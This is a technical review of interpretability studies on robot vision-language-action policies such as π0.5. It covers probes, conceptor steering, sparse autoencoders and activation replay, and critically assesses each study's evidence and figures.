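### Reading a quantity and correcting it

A researcher who already knows which quantity to control doesn't need an SAE. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted a linear probe to the average activation $x$ over all tokens, giving a reading $\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$ of, for example, the gripper's height. If the reading rises above an allowed maximum, they add the following vector to every token:

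$$u = (\xi_{max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

This is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the limit. For example, if $W = (3, 4)$, the limit is 0.5 and the reading is 0.8, then $u = (-0.036, -0.048)$, which lowers the reading by 0.3. The same rule can enforce a minimum, and it makes no change while the reading is within the allowed range. The correction therefore depends on the current reading, unlike a fixed steering vector.

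The probes worked on four policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, though robot states were generally easier to read than actions. This is partly expected, since some policies receive the robot's state as an input. The formula controls only the probe's output, so the tests on whole episodes matter more. With π0.5, in LIBERO and on a real arm, the method kept behaviour within the limits more often without reducing task performance, and it increased computing time by about 1%.

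Probes can also test whether a VLA policy contains a world model. According to Swann and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari et al., 2025) tested whether probes on OpenVLA's activations can recover the transition from one state to the next. The paper proposed SAEs as a next step but did not train any.

A successful probe would show that the activations carry information about what happens next, but that information might come only from the policy's planned movement, which largely determines the next state. A stricter test would use scenes in which the same push moves a light object but not a heavy one.

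### Steering towards success

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, edited the action expert directly, and did not try to name any feature. They recorded activations from 15 attempts at a task and separated the successes from the failures. From the covariance matrix $R$ of the successful activations, they built a matrix called a conceptor:

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

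It keeps directions along which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the rest. They did the same for the failures, then combined the two matrices so that a direction survives only if it matters in successes and not in failures. If the success conceptor scales a direction by $s$ and the failure conceptor scales the same direction by $f$, the combined one scales it by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{1-f} - 1}$$

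With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the result is 0.82, so the direction is mostly kept. When both are 0.9, the result is 0.10. While the policy runs, the method multiplies each activation by $(1-\beta) I + \beta C_{steer}$, where $C_{steer}$ is the combined matrix and $\beta$ sets the steering strength.

For comparison, they steered with a single direction (the difference between average activations) and with SAE features, and fine-tuned the policy on the same 15 attempts. The average success rates, in percent, on new configurations of LIBERO-10's long tasks and of RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, were:

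| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | Single direction | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43 | 40 | 47 | 60 | 76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 31 | 42 | 49 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 50 | 62 | 69 | 75 |

COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points on three tasks with a real arm, with 15 trials per task. These are the largest practical gains from steering in this area. The LIBERO figures come from an early training checkpoint because the finished policy rarely fails on LIBERO.

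In the simulated tasks that Miao and colleagues analysed, the combined matrix keeps only about 1% of the dimensions, so the edit mostly shrinks the others. A random subspace of the same size would test whether the choice of directions matters, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

They also report that a matrix fitted on one task often helps with another, but some of the figures for this can't be right as printed. One task with an unsteered success rate of 80% supposedly gained 67 percentage points, which would put it above 100%.

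COAST can control a policy's behavior, but nobody has worked out what the surviving directions represent. Its results suggest that steering a complex outcome like success often takes more than one direction, although a single feature was enough to make π0.5 hover.

### Policies that also predict the scene

World-action models choose actions and also predict future observations. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared four of these models with three ordinary VLA policies. They trained separate SAEs on activations for the current view, the predicted future and the action, and classified the features as memorised, reactive or predictive.

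The sorting used Swann and colleagues' four statistics and three new ones. The new ones measured whether a feature's direction resembles later activations, whether the feature stays active over time, and how well it predicts the coming movements. The table gives the percentage of active features that the classifier called predictive:

| Model | When it predicts the future | Current view | Imagined future | Action |
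|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Before acting | 17.0 | 53.2 | 4.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | Together with the action | 2.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | Only in training | 13.2 | 16.9 | 59.8 |
| FastWAM | Only in training | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| π0 | Never | 0.8 | | 0.5 |
| π0.5 | Never | 1.2 | | 0.8 |
| X-VLA | Never | 0.3 | | 0.9 |

LingBot-VA's 53.2% is not very surprising, because that part of the model is meant to represent the future. The current-view column is a fairer comparison, and LingBot-VA and VLA-JEPA have many more predictive features than the ordinary policies there too. VLA-JEPA's 59.8% is less reliable because it comes from only 92 active features. Resemblance to later activations is also weak evidence of prediction, since a feature that represents a motionless table will resemble them too.

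Mai and colleagues suggest that future-oriented features are associated with better handling of objects. Cosmos Policy doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had few such features yet moved the wrong objects only about a twentieth as far as the ordinary policies did in LIBERO. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, and they didn't edit any features to test whether the robot's behaviour would change.

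### An object and its usual place

The main objection to steering results in robotics is that objects tend to appear in the same places in the training data. LIBERO has only about 20 visual environments for the 40 tasks that Swann and colleagues used, and an object usually starts in much the same spot. A feature that is active as the arm moves toward a plate could represent the plate or the part of the table where the plate usually is. If adding the feature sends the arm to the plate, either explanation could be correct.

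*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which Swann and colleagues cite, found that policies with over 90% success on LIBERO can drop to almost zero when the scenes change systematically. Such policies may be following memorized paths.

The objection matters little for the work of Häon and colleagues or Khan and colleagues, because speed, height and gripper opening don't refer to an object. It also matters little for Buurmeijer and colleagues' method when the target is a physical quantity such as the gripper's height.

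Memorised locations could more easily explain the effect of Swann and colleagues' feature 1902, because it sent the arm to a destination. The destinations differed between the three tasks, so the feature can't encode one fixed place. But the policy could have recognised each scene and gone to where it had learned to put things, whether or not the basket was there. Their steering experiments don't include moved objects.

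Jin and colleagues face a similar problem because they group events separately for each task, partly by the gripper's position. A feature that matches "grasping the mug" may therefore respond to where the gripper is.

Miao and colleagues have the best evidence against the explanation that the robot is just returning to remembered places. RoboCasa changes the kitchen layout, the objects and their positions in every episode, so a fixed path can't explain the improvement there. But COAST steers towards success in general and doesn't isolate a feature for any object, so we can't tell from it whether such a feature represents the object or its location.

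None of these studies can show whether a feature that steers the arm towards an object would still do so if the object moved. A researcher could test this by swapping the mug and the plate, applying the same edit, and checking whether the arm goes to the plate's new position or its old one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) comes closest to this test by replaying recorded activations in other episodes.

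## Replaying activations through whole robot episodes

Steering one feature at a time rarely shows whether a robot policy is heading for an object or for the object's usual place. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang instead recorded a policy's activations during one task and replayed them for whole episodes of another, while the robot acted on the result.

This is the widest test so far of text tools on action models, with more than 420,000 rollouts. It covers five VLA policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.5, the smaller flow-matching policies X-VLA and SmolVLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens. A sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions and serves as a control. All the tests ran in simulation, on LIBERO and three other benchmarks, except for one set on a physical arm.

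### Recording task A, acting in task B

The method, activation injection, extends activation patching from one forward pass to a whole episode:

1. The policy completes task A, and the researchers save its activations $H_t^A$ at every time step $t$.
2. They put the robot in the scene for task B and give it the instruction for task B.
3. At every time step, the policy processes the current camera images, but the recording overwrites the activations at the chosen layers: $H_t^B \leftarrow H_t^A$.
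4. The remaining layers finish the computation, the robot carries out the movement, and the cycle repeats with new images.

In the main test on π0.5, recorded activations replaced those in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions that represent planned movements. In under 5% of episodes, the recording ended before the episode did, and the policy continued unaided.

Grant and colleagues reasoned that if the activations represented the task as a concept, the policy would apply it to scene B and move the arm to an object there. If they represented a path, the arm would repeat the path from task A, whatever was on the table.

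### How often the arm followed the recording

To tell which task the arm was following, they compared the direction of each action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

A positive value means that the action resembles task A's more than task B's. The override rate is the share of positive values after discarding near-ties:

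$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\right]$$

Discarding near-ties can change the override rate a lot, because the rate is then the share of clear cases that followed the recording, rather than the share of all cases. In X-VLA, near-ties made up 60% of time steps, and the rate fell from 99.8% to 39.5% when they were included in the total. In π0.5, they made up only 0.3% of time steps.

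The table gives override rates and success at task B, in percent. "Gripper velocity" compares how the gripper moved instead of the full action.

| Policy | Actions, near-ties excluded | Actions, all cases | Gripper velocity, all cases | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | | 0.0 |
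| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The result is solid for π0.5 and fairly strong for OpenVLA-OFT, though the paper describes OpenVLA-OFT's measure as action-based in one place and velocity-based in another. For GR00T, the result depends on the measure. When measured by velocity, the gripper's motion hardly ever followed task A, and near-ties were too rare to explain this, at only 5.6% of cases. Success at task B collapsed in all five policies, but this shows only that the injection did damage.

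In SmolVLA, replaying the action expert's activations gave an override rate of 78.6%, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part, where replay mostly made the arm stall. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower overall rate to the way its two parts alternate. A weaker edit could also explain the lower rate, because their software could replace only what each MLP adds to SmolVLA's residual stream, while in the other policies it replaced the whole stream.

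ACT's rate was 0%, but the injection didn't change its output at all, so ACT can't serve as a control for this test.

Even in π0.5, an "override" can be a loose match to the recording. When the researchers shuffled the recording's time steps, they still counted 87% of episodes as overridden in one set of tests and 70 to 83% in another. A robot can't perform a task with its steps in random order, so the measure must partly reflect the robot's general direction of travel.

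Comparing whole paths is a stricter test. On two LIBERO suites, the gripper's path was closer to task A's than to task B's in 91% and 86% of episodes. On the suite of long tasks, it was closer to task A's in only 46% of episodes, although the action measure gave 96% for the same episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute the low figure to injected episodes that ended early.

The content of the recording matters. Replacing it with random directions of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance.

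### A replay on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues concluded that the action expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed places in the robot's workspace. In their account, the vision-language part selects the movement and the action expert carries it out.

They tested this on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 human-guided episodes of seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a plush toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. They recorded each task and replayed it under the other's instruction, again at layers 16 and 17. The table shows how often the arm performed the recorded task:

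| Condition | Replaying the blocks task | Replaying the toy task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with the toy, the arm reached for it but didn't manage to grasp it, and only then went elsewhere.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed there, usually on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without the injected activations, the same policy went to the object's new position.

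### Why the arm could hardly do anything else

These results are weaker evidence for stored coordinates than they appear, because the recording replaced layer 17, the last of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (numbered from 0). By that layer, the network has almost finished computing the movement, so overwriting it at every movement position discards everything the earlier layers worked out from the current scene.

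The flow-matching equations make this exact. With the last layer overwritten, every velocity $v_k^A$ that the policy adds to its starting noise comes from the recording, so

$$A_{injected} = \varepsilon_B + \delta \sum_k v_k^A = A_{recorded} + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the starting noise in the recorded and injected runs. If the two runs use the same noise, the policy must output the recorded movement exactly, whatever its cameras show.

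Grant and colleagues derived this relation in an appendix and therefore reused the recorded noise on the UR10e. In a simulated check, reusing the recorded noise reproduced the original action exactly. With two draws of fresh noise, the resulting actions differed from the original by 2.18 and 3.73, both more than twice the original action's length of 1.03. Their main simulations used fresh noise, which may be one reason the arm's path often differed from the recording.

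The 50 returns to the old position therefore reveal little about what the activations represent. Replaying the recorded motor commands would have sent the arm to the same place. Even if the recorded policy had found the toy by sight and computed a path to it, its last layer would contain that path, and replaying the layer would repeat the path after someone moved the toy. Similarly, in a text model, copying the last-layer activation from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is" produces "Paris", but this doesn't show how the model represents France.

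Even the phrase "absolute workspace coordinates" claims more than the evidence supports. In simulation, π0.5's actions are changes in the gripper's position and angle, so a replayed sequence ends in the recorded place only if the arm starts from the same pose. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates could be relative to the scene and suggest testing this by shifting the whole scene. But with the last layer overwritten, the policy would produce the same movements in the shifted scene either way.

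Their controls rule out other explanations but not forced replay. The random directions show that not every large disturbance produces task A. After fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the data, the override rate was still 54 of 54 episodes, which they take as evidence that the binding doesn't come from how much data the policy saw. But a forced replay would give the same result with any amount of data.

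The most relevant control mixed the recording with the policy's live activations. The arm followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes when the recording made up 25% of the mixture, and in 34 of 35 when it made up 50%. At 50%, live activations supplied the other half at each layer, so the recording no longer fully determined the policy's activations.

But the mixing happened at two layers in a row. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives, the recording's share of the final activation at strength $\alpha$ is roughly

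$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^2$$

The recording makes up 44% of the final activation at a strength of 25%, and 75% at a strength of 50%. By this rough calculation, the arm switched to task A once the recording made up most of the final activation, as one would expect from simply averaging two finished movements.

### Edits that let the policy compute its own movement

Grant and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which changes the policy's goal and lets the later layers compute the movement from the current images. In a scene that allowed several tasks, they replaced the instruction with filler text of the same length. Then they added one direction to the instruction tokens at layer 2 of PaliGemma, the vision-language part of π0.5. The direction was the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler.

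| Condition | Intended task completed |
|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Direction for the intended task | 113 of 150 |
| Random direction, same size | 6 of 150 |
| Direction for another task | 2 of 150 |
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |

This is much better evidence of control than the replay, because the action expert still had to compute the movement from the current images. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though all three needed a different vector at each position, and failed in OpenVLA-OFT. The edits restored familiar goals with the objects in their usual places, so they can't show whether the policy represents the object or its location.

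Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, replaced what π0.5's action expert reads from the model's vision-language part with the version for another task. The arm ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, probably in part because the swap also replaced the live view of the scene.

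Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5 without injecting activations, and the results are evidence against a fixed path. When they moved the target by 10 cm, the policy followed it in 25 of 30 episodes. When they swapped the target with another object, the policy mostly went to the target's usual place. In nine further trials, they swapped the objects and also shifted the one now in the target's usual place. The policy followed that wrong object to its new position every time. They describe this as "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback". The policy seems to select a familiar movement and then adjust it using its cameras.

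Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that the instruction can make π0.5 reach for the familiar place. After they swapped the positions of the named object and another object, five of six VLA policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object used to be. π0.5 reached the named object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 excluding positions it knew from other tasks.

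They then blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement, one at a time. Successful reaches fell from 29 to 0 when image patches could not attend to the instruction, and rose from 29 to 64 when the action expert could not attend to it directly. So π0.5 uses the picture to locate the named object, but the direct route often overrides it. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, which is why ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

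Zhang, Li and colleagues used this finding to correct the policy. At each refinement step, they strengthened the effect of the route through the image and removed the direct route's effect. On a benchmark with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

π0.5 has memorized locations, and they often determine where the arm goes. But these experiments don't support the idea that the action expert stores a fixed set of coordinates, since the same expert reaches more of the moved objects when it has no direct access to the instruction.

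### Instructions that a probe can read

Grant and colleagues also tested whether the policies use their instructions. A linear probe on the late layers could identify the type of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet some policies did well with no instruction at all. These are success rates in percent on two LIBERO suites:

| Policy | Object, instruction | Object, none | Goal, instruction | Goal, none |
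|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | | |

The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the image can't show which task to do. In LIBERO-Object the image often shows the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the prompt. The prompt there is a clear example of information that a probe can read but the policy barely uses. The high probe score isn't surprising, since the prompt is one of the policy's inputs and an untrained network might well preserve it too.

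VLA policies do use language. Without an instruction, π0.5 lost about two thirds of its success on LIBERO-Object, and SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts. In their patching experiments, Wulff and Cangelosi also found that an empty instruction strongly affected π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

It is harder to establish how a policy uses the words in its instructions. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. This suggests that it responds to familiar phrases without understanding the sentence, although its robot training probably included few negative instructions.

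Grant and colleagues also found that changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up, and concluded that the policy doesn't use the name to decide where to go. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 usually went to where it had learned to find that object. This clear change of destination is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant effect.

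Another of Grant and colleagues' experiments is weaker evidence that vision dominates than they suggest. They recorded PaliGemma's activations under the correct instruction and injected them into runs with no instruction, which raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 6% to 80%. But PaliGemma processes the instruction along with the images, so the injected activations also put back the missing instruction.

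Published scores for changed instructions also need care. Chen and colleagues found that the released code for the LIBERO-PRO benchmark gave policies the original instruction but scored them on the changed task. With the right instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 11 to 53% of episodes, depending on the suite. The benchmark's tests with moved objects don't have this fault.

### Accurate reconstructions that ruin the task

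Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on the five policies and found features associated with 79 concepts, such as "open" and "wine bottle". Removing one of these features had no effect on the success rate in 54% of the concept-task pairs tested in π0.5 and 92% of those in OpenVLA-OFT, perhaps because several features carry the same concept. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of the removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

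They also replaced activations with SAE reconstructions while the policy ran, and compared three kinds of SAE. The per-token version encodes each position separately. The averaged version encodes the mean over all positions and writes the same reconstruction back to each one. The temporal version works per token but has an extra loss that makes codes at neighbouring time steps more alike. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over layers, with the per-token version's reconstruction error on a scale where 0 is perfect:

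| Policy | Unmodified | Per token | Temporal | Averaged | Per-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 3.3 | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 46.2 | 7.3 | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 23.5 | 80.4 | 0.008 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 66.4 | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 0.010 |

In π0.5, the averaged version had an $R^2$ above 0.95, yet success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two positions in a planned movement have the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the second number tells the gripper to open or close. Their average is $(10, 0)$. An SAE that rebuilds this average perfectly accounts for

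$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 99\%$$

of the squared length of each original activation, but the gripper no longer receives a signal to open or close. π0.5 plans 50 movements at once, and with the same vector at every position it can't tell the approach from the grasp or the release.

More generally, if $e$ is the reconstruction error and $J$ describes how the action responds to small changes in the activation, the action changes by about

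$$\Delta a \approx J e$$

SAE training minimises the size of $e$, but the robot's behaviour depends on $Je$. A small error in a direction that controls the gripper can therefore affect behaviour more than a large error in another direction. When the robot carries out the altered movement, its later camera images change too. Per-token SAEs had a nine times larger error in OpenVLA-OFT than in X-VLA, but reduced success by only 15 points in OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 45 in X-VLA.

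Swann and colleagues also averaged over tokens, but they avoided this loss because they steered without replacing the original activations. Their SAEs still couldn't learn features that distinguish one position from another.

The results also depend on how the SAE's output is put back into the policy. The simple method replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Jin and colleagues used "residual write-back" for their edits, which keeps the original activation and adds only the change produced by editing the SAE's code.

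In one comparison per model with averaged SAEs, switching to residual write-back raised success from 0 to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82% in GR00T and from 3.3 to 100% in X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5. This makes residual write-back the safer way to edit a policy, but it doesn't show that the averaged SAE captured what the policy needs, because the policy receives its original activation whenever the SAE's code is left unedited.

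These comparisons also cast doubt on the claim that some architectures tolerate averaging. The paper reports average success rates of about 80% for X-VLA and GR00T with averaged SAEs, and says all its averaged-SAE results use replacement. But in the single comparisons, replacement left both policies' success rates near zero, and elsewhere the paper says the two policies tolerate averaging only with residual write-back. The table may therefore mix the two methods, which would explain why X-VLA appears to do better with the averaged code than with the more detailed one.

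In the original OpenVLA, inserting even a per-token SAE gave 0% task success at every layer except the last, although the SAEs had an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.96. Jin and colleagues found much the same. In OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, task success was as high as 99.2% with an SAE inserted.

Grant and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, blame small errors that push action tokens into the wrong bins. This is plausible, but shifting a token to a neighbouring bin barely changes the movement, so some errors must have been larger or have built up from one token to the next. OpenVLA-OFT also plans eight time steps in a single pass, so the two policies differ in more than their action format.

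The temporal loss lowered success in all five policies compared with per-token SAEs, although a similar loss made SAE features more stable in video encoders. At one layer, the average cosine similarity between codes at neighbouring time steps rose from 0.86 to 0.997. The active features already overlapped heavily from step to step, so the loss mainly evened out their strengths. Changes in those strengths may have given the policy information about how far the movement had progressed.

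In GR00T, the robot succeeded less often with the temporal SAEs than with the per-token ones, even though their reconstruction error was slightly lower (0.008 compared with 0.010), so reconstruction error didn't reveal the damage. Grant and colleagues tried the temporal loss only at its published default weight. A lower weight might make the features more stable without removing the information the policy uses to track its progress.
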